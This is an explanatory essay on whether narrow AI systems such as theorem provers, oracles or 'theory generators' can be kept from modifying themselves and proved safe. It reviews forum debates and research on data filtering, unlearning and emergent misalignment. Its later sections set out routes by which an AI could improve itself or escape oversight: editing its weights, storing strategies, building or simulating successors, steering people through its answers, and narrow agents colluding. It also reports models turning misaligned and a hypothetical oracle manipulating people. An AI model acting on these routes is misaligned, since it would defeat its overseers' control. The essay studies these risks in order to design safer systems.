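# Whether narrow AI systems are less able to modify themselves, and whether their limits make safety provable

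## The proposal for an AI that only generates theories

Most software does one kind of job. A chess engine, for example, can't plan a route. Researchers call such programs narrow, in contrast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle roughly the whole range of tasks that people can. Much of the worry about AI safety concerns AGI, especially an AGI that repeatedly rewrites itself or builds better versions of itself. Several people have therefore suggested first building a powerful but narrow AI, keeping it to a harmless subject such as mathematics, and using it to work out how to make AGI safe.

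This idea appears in a comment on *Neutral AI*, a post from around 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. The commenter imagines that neuroscience has explained how the brain comes up with theories in physics and mathematics, and asks whether engineers could then "emulate just this part" and get a "complicated calculator/theory generator that can't modify itself or do much else". The machine would use only the computing power people gave it, so it would not turn the Earth into a computer. It could help prove theorems about Friendliness, or explore mathematics and physics much faster than people do.

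Friendliness is the older term for an AI's reliably acting in line with human interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly" for an AI whose design makes it benevolent. Ben Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) reconstructed why the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, wanted proofs of Friendliness. On his account, it reasoned that an advanced AGI built without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably become much more capable very quickly, and would probably end up with values too far from human ones for people to be happy or even survive. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, said many researchers shared the fear that a self-improving AI could become so much more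 powerful than humans that nobody could stop it. On that view, the proof is needed before anyone builds an AGI, so a machine that was very good at proofs and otherwise harmless would be very useful.

### An AI without goals

The post above the comment is about an AI with no goals at all, which its author calls neutral. An unfriendly AI, by contrast, has goals that conflict with ours, and a Friendly AI roughly shares ours. The neutral AI is modelled on Cyc, a collection of common-sense facts that people have entered by hand since the 1980s, with software that draws inferences from them. Cyc does nothing until someone asks it a question. It then runs a fixed set of routines and stops, whether or not it has found an answer. The author concedes that this could be described as a temporary goal of answering the question. But Cyc lacks goal-directedness in a stronger sense, the degree to which a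 system favours some outcomes in the world over others and acts accordingly.

Can anyone build a useful AI that works like this, and would it be much less dangerous than an AI with goals?

The author lists many people who would deny that such an AI could be useful, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and anyone who thinks that intelligence has to grow out of acting in an environment. Language researchers were similarly divided between those who wrote grammar and knowledge into programs by hand and those who let programs learn statistics from text. The author sided with the first group at least far enough to say that Dreyfus had confused what AI researchers were doing with what a computer can do. Practice has since moved to the second approach, and today's language models learn from text. This matters for the argument because much of Cyc's apparent safety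 comes from the fact that people wrote its routines and can read them.

Whether such an AI would be dangerous depends on whether we can stop it from acquiring more resources than a question warrants, and from adopting the goal of increasing its own intelligence as a step towards an answer.

The post illustrates the resource problem with a physicist who asks whether the Higgs boson exists and does not want the AI to use the Earth to build a supercollider. Capping the resources the AI may use on each question might be enough. But the author thinks an AI with thorough knowledge, including of human economics and motivations, may plan to stay within the cap by manipulating people, since manipulation might not count as a use of resources. Such mistakes could be very large. The author's hunch is that their sizes would follow a power law, with many small mistakes and a few that nobody could reverse.

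A mistake of that sort at least does not build on itself, but the goal of becoming more intelligent might. Self-modification is a change that a system brings about in its own code, weights or decision procedure. Self-improvement is self-modification that raises capability, or the building of a more capable successor, meaning a later system that the AI designs, approves or turns itself into. The post's author holds that if we can keep an AI from adopting greater intelligence as a subgoal, we probably need not fear a runaway. This argument covers an AI that sets out to improve itself, but it does not obviously cover one that somebody asks for a better design.

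### What safety costs in power

The author is confident that safe neutral designs exist, because many were already running. The main example is hierarchical task-network planning, in which a programmer writes plan components in advance and the software pieces them together. A travel planner of this kind might break "get to the airport" into "call a taxi, ride, pay", because someone wrote that breakdown in. It will never plan to hijack a bus, because no one wrote that in. The same limit means that such systems, in the author's words, "can't do much". Power therefore trades off against safety, and it is unknown how much power a completely safe system can have, or whether giving up a little safety would gain a lot of power.

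SemRep gives some idea of how far the safe region might extend. The author had worked on this program at the US National Institutes of Health, where it parsed medical articles to answer questions of the form "Has anyone said X?" It needed very little general understanding of language. Its categories were things like drug, disease and gene, and its verbs were things like "increases" or "is a symptom of". When it found a phrase such as "is present in", it looked left for a symptom and right for a disease, and mostly ignored the words between. The author then spent a day adding a feature to find between one and four statements that together imply X. The program wrote its findings as logical statements, and a standard inference engine combined them. The author judged this a huge advance in capability at little or no extra risk. The feature was unfinished, because a search of 100,000 abstracts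 finds many contradictory statements and the program needs some way to choose between them. Nobody ever used it, and the author's boss was angry about the time spent on it.

This narrow program could, in a small way, put together a conclusion that no single article contained. Nobody measured the risk, but it is hard to see where any would have come from. Another commenter doubted that such cases generalise. An AI that could answer interesting questions by combining information in new ways would need limits on what people could ask it, since someone might request the source code for another kind of AI. The commenter suspected that setting those limits is "FAI-complete", meaning as hard as building a Friendly AI in the first place. One reply was that weak programs had already done interesting work. An automated theorem prover had helped to settle the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra,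 and Simon Colton had built software that invented mathematical definitions and made conjectures about them. Another reply was that the owners could control who gets to ask, and that cars are fairly safe even though people can crash them on purpose.

The most pessimistic commenter in the thread argued that nearly all the optimism about AGI rests on the hope that it will understand the world well enough to construct a better AI, which a safe system by definition will not do. If this is right, safe systems can be useful tools, but few would change the world. The proposal for a theory generator in effect assumes that the argument is wrong.

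### The four claims in the comment

A theory generator, as the term is used from here on, proposes hypotheses, conjectures or explanations and does nothing else. The comment packs four claims about it into two sentences:

1. Engineers can isolate the faculty that forms theories from the rest of intelligence.
2. Once isolated, it cannot modify itself.
3. It uses only the computing power that people give it.
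4. It can help to prove theorems about Friendliness.

The proposal depends on the claims that the faculty for generating theories can be isolated and that the isolated faculty could not modify itself. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. The first is about how minds work, and the comment makes it conditional on future neuroscience. The commenter gives no argument for the second, and seems to treat the inability to self-modify as part of what it means to be narrow.

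Being narrow does not by definition prevent an AI from modifying itself. Generality is the range of different kinds of task at which a system is competent, and self-modification is one particular thing a system might do. People are general but cannot edit their own neurons, while a system might be competent at very little except writing AI software. According to *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis”*, a summary of the philosopher's 2010 article, an intelligence explosion need not presuppose any measurable "general intelligence". Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, writes that the AI industry, which once stood out for its pursuit of general intelligence, has converged on "the targeted pursuit of coding and AI research", which is a narrow target and the skill that self-improvement requires. Whether a theory generator would be safe in this respect depends on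 what it is good at, since mathematics is closer to AI research than medical abstracts are.

The claim about computing power depends partly on what people do. A program on a sealed machine gets more processors only if someone installs them, and the owners of a machine that produced excellent physics would have good reason to install more.

A machine that knows only mathematics and physics could not state a Friendliness theorem by itself. The theorem would have to define human interests, or what it is to act in accordance with them, and someone outside the machine would have to supply that definition in formal terms. The machine could then search for a proof, but it could not tell whether the definition matched what its writers intended.

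In the thread's only direct reply to the proposal, the writer argues that proving theorems is a narrow task that never leaves the confines of a formal logic, and is therefore "probably completely safe". Generating theorems "would benefit from more general cognitive abilities", which the writer thinks makes it more open-ended and potentially dangerous. A program that proves theorems searches for a chain of permitted steps leading to a given statement, and the rules of logic determine whether it has succeeded. To generate theorems worth having, a program must also pick out the few interesting statements from endlessly many true but boring ones, and the rules of logic don't determine which are interesting.

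The commenter asked for an AI that generates theories, but the reply offers reassurance only about one that proves theorems, which leaves out much of what the commenter wanted. The reassurance also doesn't extend to physics, where a theory has to fit observations as well as follow from axioms. However, Colton's programs did generate conjectures, and nobody thought the programs were general or dangerous, so picking out good conjectures at that level evidently does not require broad intelligence. The thread doesn't settle whether new physics or a theory of Friendliness would require it.

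### What one can restrict

"Narrow" tends to cover several limits at once. A designer can restrict at least four things about a system, and everyday software includes examples of each.

Domain restriction limits what a system knows or can reason about. A pocket calculator, for example, represents numbers and nothing else. In a later discussion, under *Bounded AI might be viable*, one participant describes as ideal an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain and badly about general problems "like how to take over the world". Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, proposed outlawing AGI agents that model the world while leaving narrow-AI robots alone, but added that he was not sure exactly how to draw the line.

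A designer can also limit a system's affordances, the actions and output channels open to it, without limiting its knowledge. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive. The example comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Tool AI*, he coined that term for AI that people use as an instrument and that does not act on goals of its own. The related wiki page *Oracle AI* describes a superintelligent system that only answers questions. An oracle may know everything about people and still have only one narrow output channel, which makes it nearly the opposite of a theory generator that knows only mathematics.

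Even a narrow output channel can carry a lot of information. One commenter under *Neutral AI* objected that a system asked for the best way to make paperclips would reply with the design of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. The user rwallace answered that no manufacturer asks for that. A manufacturer wants a certain number of paperclips, cheaply and on time, and conquering the world first would be a very bad way to get them. This seems right about ordinary questions, but it makes safety depend on the asker, and the channel would pass a dangerous design as readily as a harmless one.

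Restricting goals means building a system that does not favour some outcomes over others, as a weather model computes the chance of rain without favouring sunshine. Yudkowsky has argued that this cannot last in a sufficiently intelligent system. As *Oracle AI* summarises him, a system that arrives at correct beliefs must select them from a vast number of wrong ones, and that selection is an optimisation process with correct belief as its goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so an oracle might conclude that it should convert all the matter around it into computers. The argument is weakest where it moves from selecting beliefs to acting on the world. Cyc also selects answers, and then it stops. More hardware would improve its answers, but it does not follow that any part of the program ranks futures by how much hardware they contain. The argument is stronger against a system that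 chooses how to find things out. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who examined oracles at length, concluded that they are probably safer than unconfined AGIs.

The last kind of limit is on resources, such as time, memory, money and energy. A chess app that gives its engine five seconds a move restricts only resources. Such limits can guarantee little, as another suggestion in the *Neutral AI* thread shows. One commenter wanted a third sub-question, about whether the AI would alter the thing it had been asked about. Instead of estimating an answer about a person from genetics and lifestyle, a system might find that it could get an exact one by killing the person, which would use hardly any resources.

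The comment proposes a theory generator with at least three of these limits. The machine knows physics and mathematics, cannot "do much else", and runs on the computers it has. The absence of goals comes from the post above the comment. To assess the claim that such a system could not modify itself, we need to know which limit is supposed to prevent it, because a calculator and a chess engine on a timer are safe for unrelated reasons.

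### Producing proofs and being the subject of one

A proof of safety shows that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of how the system must behave. For the software that controls a lift, the specification might be that the doors never open unless the position sensor reads level with a floor. An engineer can prove that the code meets this specification, but the proof doesn't cover a broken sensor. To prove that passengers are safe, the engineer also needs a world model, a description of how the environment behaves, which here has to include the sensor, the cable and the motor. If that description is wrong, people can still get hurt even though the theorem remains true.

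Under the comment's proposal, the theory generator would prove that the more powerful AI people want to make safe satisfies a specification of Friendliness. Proving that the generator itself satisfies some specification, such as never writing to its own code, would require a different proof. People confuse the two proofs because "provably safe narrow AI" could refer to either.

A system can produce a good proof even if nothing has been proved about the system itself. When a theorem prover settled the Robbins conjecture, mathematicians needed to check only the proof, not the prover's reliability. For proofs in a fully formal language, a proof checker can do this. It is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether or not G is trustworthy, which is the attraction of a system that outputs only proofs. Conversely, an engineer could probably prove a good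 deal about a task-network planner, including that it never takes a step outside its library, but the planner would be no help in proving theorems about A.

The thread contains no proof that G is safe. One commenter judged theorem provers in general to be "probably completely safe". That may well be correct, but it rests on an informal picture of what such programs do, and people wanted theorems about Friendliness because they did not trust such informal pictures of A. How much this matters depends on how strong G has to be. A prover on the scale of the one that worked on the Robbins conjecture hardly needs a safety theorem, but the builders of a machine that can settle questions the best human theorists could not might want a guarantee before they switched it on. The 2026 theorem about Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, is meant to supply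 that kind of guarantee.

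## Whether theory-forming ability can be separated from general ability

The proposal assumes that some part of the brain comes up with theories and that engineers could copy that part alone. Whether such a part exists depends on how the brain is organised. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong post, contrasts two views of this organisation.

The older view, evolved modularity, comes from evolutionary psychology, mainly from the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. In this view, the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolution shaped for particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food or watching for predators. Genes specify most of the machinery, and learning adjusts it. In the other view, the brain is a universal learner. Genes supply a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and people learn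 everything else, from language to physics.

Modularity would help the proposal if engineers could copy one module and leave the rest. But physics is only a few centuries old, so evolution can't have built a module for it. Physicists must be using some combination of modules that evolved for other purposes, and nobody knows which ones. A participant in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a LessWrong thread of objections to worries about AI, supports modularity with the Wason selection task. Many people fail this logic puzzle in its abstract form but easily solve it when it is about a familiar situation. If human reasoning depends that heavily on familiar content, a theory-forming part without that content might not reason well.

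If the brain is a universal learner, copying its learning mechanism would give engineers a general learner, which the proposal was meant to avoid. They could instead copy what a physicist's brain has learned. On this view, adult brains do contain specialised regions, because learning produced them. But it would be difficult to separate the physics from everything else the same brain learned.

The post favours the universal learner. Its best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. On the other side, a century of brain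 maps shows the same regions doing the same jobs in nearly everyone, which looks innate. The ferret and echolocation experiments show that cortex is flexible about which sense it serves, but neither tested whether one mechanism handles both physics and, for example, social understanding.

Another participant in the thread thinks the dispute matters less than it seems, because an AI equal to humans would need a module that can create other modules, and such a module could probably also create an improved version of itself. A machine that invents new physics might well need a module like that, since a new theory usually brings new ways of calculating.

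To test whether theory-forming ability can be separated from general ability, researchers can try to make artificial neural networks narrow and measure which abilities the networks lose and keep. They can't do the same experiment on people, because they can't remove only a physicist's ability to do physics.

### Training only on the subject

The obvious method is to train a network on one subject only. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training changes them to reduce the network's errors on its examples. Narrow training can work extremely well. Programs that play chess or predict the shapes of proteins outperform people at those tasks without any knowledge of other subjects. Yet Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of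 Roman history and home cooking, and that most specialised models are general ones with some extra training. They asked whether some narrow skills can be learned only from broad data.

Their test uses strings of 64 task bits and four control bits, each a zero or a one. Each control bit, when it is on, selects its own group of four task bits. The network has to output the parity of all the selected bits together, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. It has to combine four bits when one control bit is on, and sixteen when all four are on. Sixteen-bit parity is very hard to learn by gradual improvement because a network that keeps track of only fifteen of the bits still does no better than chance.

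When the training data mixed the four simple tasks with the combined one, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the combined task, none of the 40 did. This is probably because a network trained on the simple tasks as well computes four small parities in its first layer and combines them in its second, so it never has to handle all sixteen bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster and more often than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the combined task from the mixed data, so the broader data must also help in some other way.

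The extra data that helped consisted of the simpler parts of the same skill, so the experiment gives no evidence that a network has to learn unrelated subjects before it can learn physics. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. For a theory generator, the result means that a training set of only advanced theories would probably fail, and that the set also has to include the simpler mathematics those theories build on.

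The researchers who proposed Scientist AI think general models are so capable partly because knowledge of many fields lets them reason by analogy between those fields. If they're right, losing that breadth would hurt a theory generator more than most narrow systems, since physicists have often found theories by analogy, for example by treating light as a wave like those on water. We can't tell from the parity experiment how much of this ability a physics machine would lose.

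### Cutting down a general model

If broad training is necessary, one could train a general model and then prune it, cutting away everything except the wanted skill. Michaud and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time, measured how much this changed the network's errors on the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. They then trained the remaining network briefly to repair the damage. If each skill had its own neurons, only the wanted skill would remain.

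The researchers tried this on networks that had learned two separate combined parity tasks. The two tasks often shared neurons. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the network's ability to do the first task, a little training often restored part of its ability to do the second. How hard the tasks were to separate varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

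The researchers found a remedy that worked in this toy case. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted task, adding a penalty of λ Σ ‖w_g‖ to its error. Here w_g is the vector of weights attached to neuron g, ‖w_g‖ is that vector's length, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty tends to shut down whole neurons instead of shrinking all the weights a little. After this training, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted task, however much or little they pruned.

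Distillation is another way to get a small, specialised network from a large, general one. It trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the general network's output probabilities on examples from the chosen subject. Michaud and colleagues compared the methods on recognising handwritten even digits and predicting Python code. Pruning beat distillation and training a small network from scratch on both tasks.

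Oddly, in the Python experiment, deleting components at random worked about as well after repair training as deleting the ones that looked least relevant to Python. There was apparently no separate set of Python neurons to keep. The researchers did not test what else the pruned language models could do, so we know that the models are smaller and good at Python, but not whether they are narrow, which is what matters for safety.

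Michaud and colleagues end with a question much like the one about brains. If a general model is a large collection of separate circuits, developers should be able to transfer the relevant ones into a competent specialist. If its intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm, building a specialist as strong as the generalist could be hard. Their results don't show which is the case.

### Removing knowledge, or never supplying it

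A less ambitious aim is to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject while preserving its general ability. Researchers call this unlearning when they do it to a finished model. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while the model processes other text as before. Another method, circuit breaking, works similarly.

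Unlearning tends to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo unlearning methods. In its tests, training on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly undid circuit breaking. That text didn't contain the targeted knowledge, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept the knowledge out from the beginning. They wanted language models that were ignorant of biology relevant to weapons, and they filtered the training data in two stages:

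1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document that contained fewer than two of the terms went straight through.
2. A small classifier, which had learned from examples to tell the worrying biology from the ordinary kind, read the remaining documents and rejected the worrying ones.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list caught, about 8% of the main training data. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On the harder form of the test, where a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at about chance level. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The models also substantially resisted retraining on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and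 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) later made filtering more precise by applying it to single tokens instead of whole documents, so a document about farming can stay in the training data without its sentence about salmonella. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

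In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The model also got worse at biology, but only by about a seventh as much as at medicine on their question-answering measure.

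Two million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of what that model originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing even the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, if a suitable dataset were available. The dataset may cost far more, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the question set and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to make. These experiments concern an outsider who has the model's weights and wants to restore the removed knowledge. No such outsider could reach a theory generator on a sealed machine, but its owners could broaden its knowledge just as cheaply, and so could the system itself if it were able to start a training run.

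Another result is a bigger problem for a theory generator. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to use them, so a filtered system lacks those facts only until someone supplies them.

A capable system may also fill gaps in its training data by itself. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned basic French from fragments scattered through English documents. Maiwald and colleagues measured a similar effect in models trained on protein sequences. Removing all viral proteins from the training data hardly affected performance on other proteins. But as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones still improved at predicting the effects of mutations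 in viral proteins, about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones did. The estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%, and some close relatives of the viral proteins were still in the data, but the models did learn something about viruses without seeing any. A theory generator is meant to work out what its data doesn't contain, more or less, so it should be better at this than a protein model.

### When narrow training changes everything else

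Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on what O'Brien and colleagues call propensities, such as a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests. They suspect this is because precise facts come from a small subset of documents, while propensities don't depend on precise facts. The most surprising result of narrow training also involves propensities.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity.

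Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and found that training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics or science had the same effect as training on insecure code, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model put robbing a bank first in a list of ways to make money quickly. They also found a pattern of internal activity that they interpreted as a toxic persona. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code.

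Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with less than 5% before. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned a narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but did not find a convincing one. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, but the results were very sensitive to trivial features of the data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this improvement largely disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers.

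Domingues and colleagues add that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways. They consider the cause unsettled. The spillover is therefore real in that several groups can produce it, but no single percentage measures its size.

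*Activation Oracles* (2025) limited the side effects of narrow training by broadening the training data, half of which was ordinary conversation. Only one of the paper's six models then showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

All these experiments started from a general model. The extra training covered one subject, but it also changed the model's behaviour on others. This is evidence against building a theory generator by training a general model further on physics, especially if some of the training material contains errors. It is much weaker evidence about a network trained only on mathematics, which could not suggest robbing a bank because it would never have learned about banks.

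### Narrow agents and collusion

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a narrow AI system with goals might be safe enough to operate if the limits on its capabilities make the risk of losing control sufficiently small. Its examples are systems for driving or for particular kinds of medical work, which people could train on limited data or distil from a general model. Designers could also limit the actions available to a system, so that a driving system can only drive. A safe general AI might even write the training data for a narrow one, leaving out subjects such as persuasion and hacking that would help the narrow system escape.

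They do not claim that this eliminates the risk. Two narrow agents with complementary skills might collude if cooperating at people's expense helped both achieve their goals. For example, a system good only at hacking and another good only at persuasion would together have much of what they need to escape. The researchers add that a narrow AI might find a way to create more capable versions of itself, and they consider an AI with no goals the safest kind.

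Collusion requires at least two goal-directed systems that can communicate. If a theory generator really has no goals, a single one on a sealed machine meets neither condition. Collusion would become a concern again if its owners connected it to other narrow systems to make it more useful, because people would then have to assess what the group could do together.

### What a theory generator could do without

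A theory generator for mathematics could probably do without medicine, virology, current affairs and most knowledge of people. The filtering experiments suggest that removing a subject does little harm to knowledge that is only distantly related, and human psychology has little to do with algebra. This is encouraging, because manipulating people was one of the main dangers that the *Neutral AI* post described. However, those experiments removed one subject from a broad collection. A theory generator would need nearly everything removed except one subject, and none of the experiments tested that on a language model.

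A system built to form theories in one subject would still need the simpler parts of that subject. A system for mathematics needs arithmetic, logic and a lot of ordinary mathematics before it can do anything new. A system for physics needs observations as well and, to judge them, some knowledge of how instruments work and fail. Learning from existing papers requires language, and a model that learns language from general text also learns a lot about people.

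Knowledge of AI is the hardest to exclude. The mathematics behind machine learning is mostly linear algebra, probability, optimisation and the theory of computation, and a useful mathematical theory generator would need all four. Its builders could filter out every paper on neural networks, much as Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and kept biology. But a system that is very good at mathematics would still have most of the knowledge needed to rediscover machine learning, and it might do so, particularly if someone asked it to.

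The machine's intended purpose makes this worse, because a request for a theorem about Friendliness would have to describe both human interests and the more powerful AI. Judging by how the filtered models handled biology abstracts, the machine could then reason about people and AI even if its builders had carefully kept both out of its training.

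## The routes to self-modification and which restrictions close them

If a machine that is very good at mathematics could rediscover machine learning, its builders can't rely on its ignorance of the field to stop it from redesigning itself. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists what an AI would need before it could start improving itself: a model of itself, the ability to read and rewrite its own source code, and a goal that it concludes it can't reach without improving. Taking away any one of these, whether the knowledge, the access or the motive, should be enough to prevent it. The list doesn't include general intelligence, and Turchin thinks dangerous self-improvement could begin in a system that is much better at writing code than at other tasks.

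Turchin's list describes an AI that sets out to rewrite its own program. An AI can also become more capable, or lead to a more capable AI, by storing methods that it later follows, by building a separate program, or by giving people ideas that they use to change it. Some of these routes require much less than the list does, and a restriction that closes one can leave the others open.

### Editing its own code or weights

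An AI that edits itself on purpose has to know roughly how its program works and which changes would help. It also needs write access to the files that hold its code or weights, and a way to restart, because a program that overwrites the instructions it is running may crash. Turchin expects an AI to avoid this by changing a copy of itself and then switching to it, so in practice this route is close to building a successor.

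Denying a system write access to its own code closes this route, however much the system knows. Turchin suggests encrypting the source code and physically separating program memory from working memory, which most computers don't do. With neural networks, developers often achieve something similar without trying. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that training and use are separate stages, so each released version of an AI can be a fixed piece of software. He compares such a system to a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve problems.

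An AI could also improve without understanding itself, by trying changes at random and keeping those that raise its score. Limiting its resources hinders this, because every change needs testing. According to Turchin, confirming that a chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new, or about a day on a home computer. Chess is easy to test because every game has a clear result.

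### Storing methods that work like a new program

A system with fixed code can still change what it does if it keeps what it has learned. Suppose a theorem prover saves every lemma it proves. Its later proofs get shorter, and hardly anyone would call that self-modification. Now suppose it also saves strategies, such as which kind of lemma to try first on which kind of problem. The code stays the same, but the saved strategies determine more and more of the system's behaviour. If they are rich enough, they amount to a program the system has written for itself. This requires only knowledge of the system's own subject and the goal of solving the next problem.

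Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, worked partly in this way. It applied rules of thumb both to problems and to the rules themselves. For an AI confined to one computer, Turchin considers this route more promising than rewriting code, since it needs less testing and is less likely to cause a crash. He guesses that learning and better rules could make such an AI 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent, but offers little evidence for this range.

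LessWrong users once debated whether an AI's design could rule out self-modification. The user who started the debate didn't see why an AI should be able to modify itself, and imagined one with three parts: a store of beliefs, a part that answers questions, and a part that chooses between options. The AI could write code into its store of beliefs, but none of its options would involve replacing its own code or changing its beliefs in unapproved ways.

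This AI would improve only by adding reasoning methods to a database, and a filter would check each addition. The filter would accept a method such as "estimate the probability of P and, if it is at least 90%, estimate the probability of Q given P", but would reject "set the probability of P to 0".

One critic replied that any AI clever enough to worry about must be able to write code that it later uses to think. Somebody would then have to determine which pieces of code are safe, both alone and in combination with every other piece. The critic expected this to be harder than securing a web browser, which engineers had never managed without constant patches. The proposer answered that proof checkers already reject every invalid proof, so a filter might do the same for methods.

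A good enough filter could ensure that no saved method ever led a prover to accept a false theorem. But it wouldn't limit what the prover became good at, because many valid methods can combine into a powerful new strategy.

Clearing the memory after each problem would close the route. Drexler lists restoring a system to an earlier saved state as one way to control what it retains. For a theory generator this would be a serious drawback, because mathematics builds on earlier results and the machine would have to start over each time. Its owners could keep the theorems and delete the strategies if the system stored them separately.

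### Building a tool or a successor

Other participants in the LessWrong debate objected to the word "itself", because a program that can't edit its own code can still write a different program. It can write a new AI without that limit, start it, and switch itself off. To write any program, it needs to know about programming, and to write a successor it needs to know about AI as well. It also needs a way to run the new program and a reason to write it.

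The proposer compared the AI to a web page. A page can contain code, but it can't replace the browser that displays it unless it has permission to start other programs. There is no need to give it that permission. It can at most imitate another browser inside its own window. Similarly, an AI that can only calculate could simulate a different AI but could not install one. Critics answered that a simulated AI might be slower but would cause largely the same problems, and that web pages already persuade people to install programs.

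I would separate two points here.

 

The proposer was right that an AI can't install a successor without permission to start programs. But it could still simulate one, and the simulated successor could use any channel its host can use, including the answers that people read. The proposer wanted researchers to read the AI's beliefs directly from storage, so that the AI couldn't choose what to tell them. A critic noted that an AI able to delete its own memories could still control its beliefs. Limits on computing time and memory also help, because a simulation can use only what its host has left over.

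A system might produce a successor even if it has no reason to build one. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), a user called Shane described a passive predictor, which takes in data, updates a huge table of probabilities and halts. He compared it to an enormous version of GZIP, the file-compression program, because compressing data well requires predicting it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the predictor searched through arbitrary programs for ones that predicted the data well. The program that predicted best might succeed because it contained a self-improving AI.

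Shane replied that he had a simpler, fixed method in mind. Yudkowsky asked whether that method could infer Newton's laws, and Shane thought it probably could not, though a variant might approximate their effects. A theory generator that couldn't find Newton's laws would be of little use to a physicist, so the generator has to search more widely than Shane's predictor. It could perhaps search through equations without running arbitrary programs, which would avoid the danger Yudkowsky described.

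### Giving people designs or advice

Even if a system only answers questions, its answers can lead people to modify it. People supply the motive, and the system needs only some useful knowledge about AI and an output that people read. Shane conceded that people might notice his own predictor would predict better if it collected its own data, make that small change, and soon have a machine that was no longer passive.

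Turchin suggests treating an AI and the organisation that develops it as one self-improving unit. His main example is Google, whose neural networks had helped design other neural networks by 2018, though people still carried out many of the steps. The speed of human thought limits how fast such a unit can improve.

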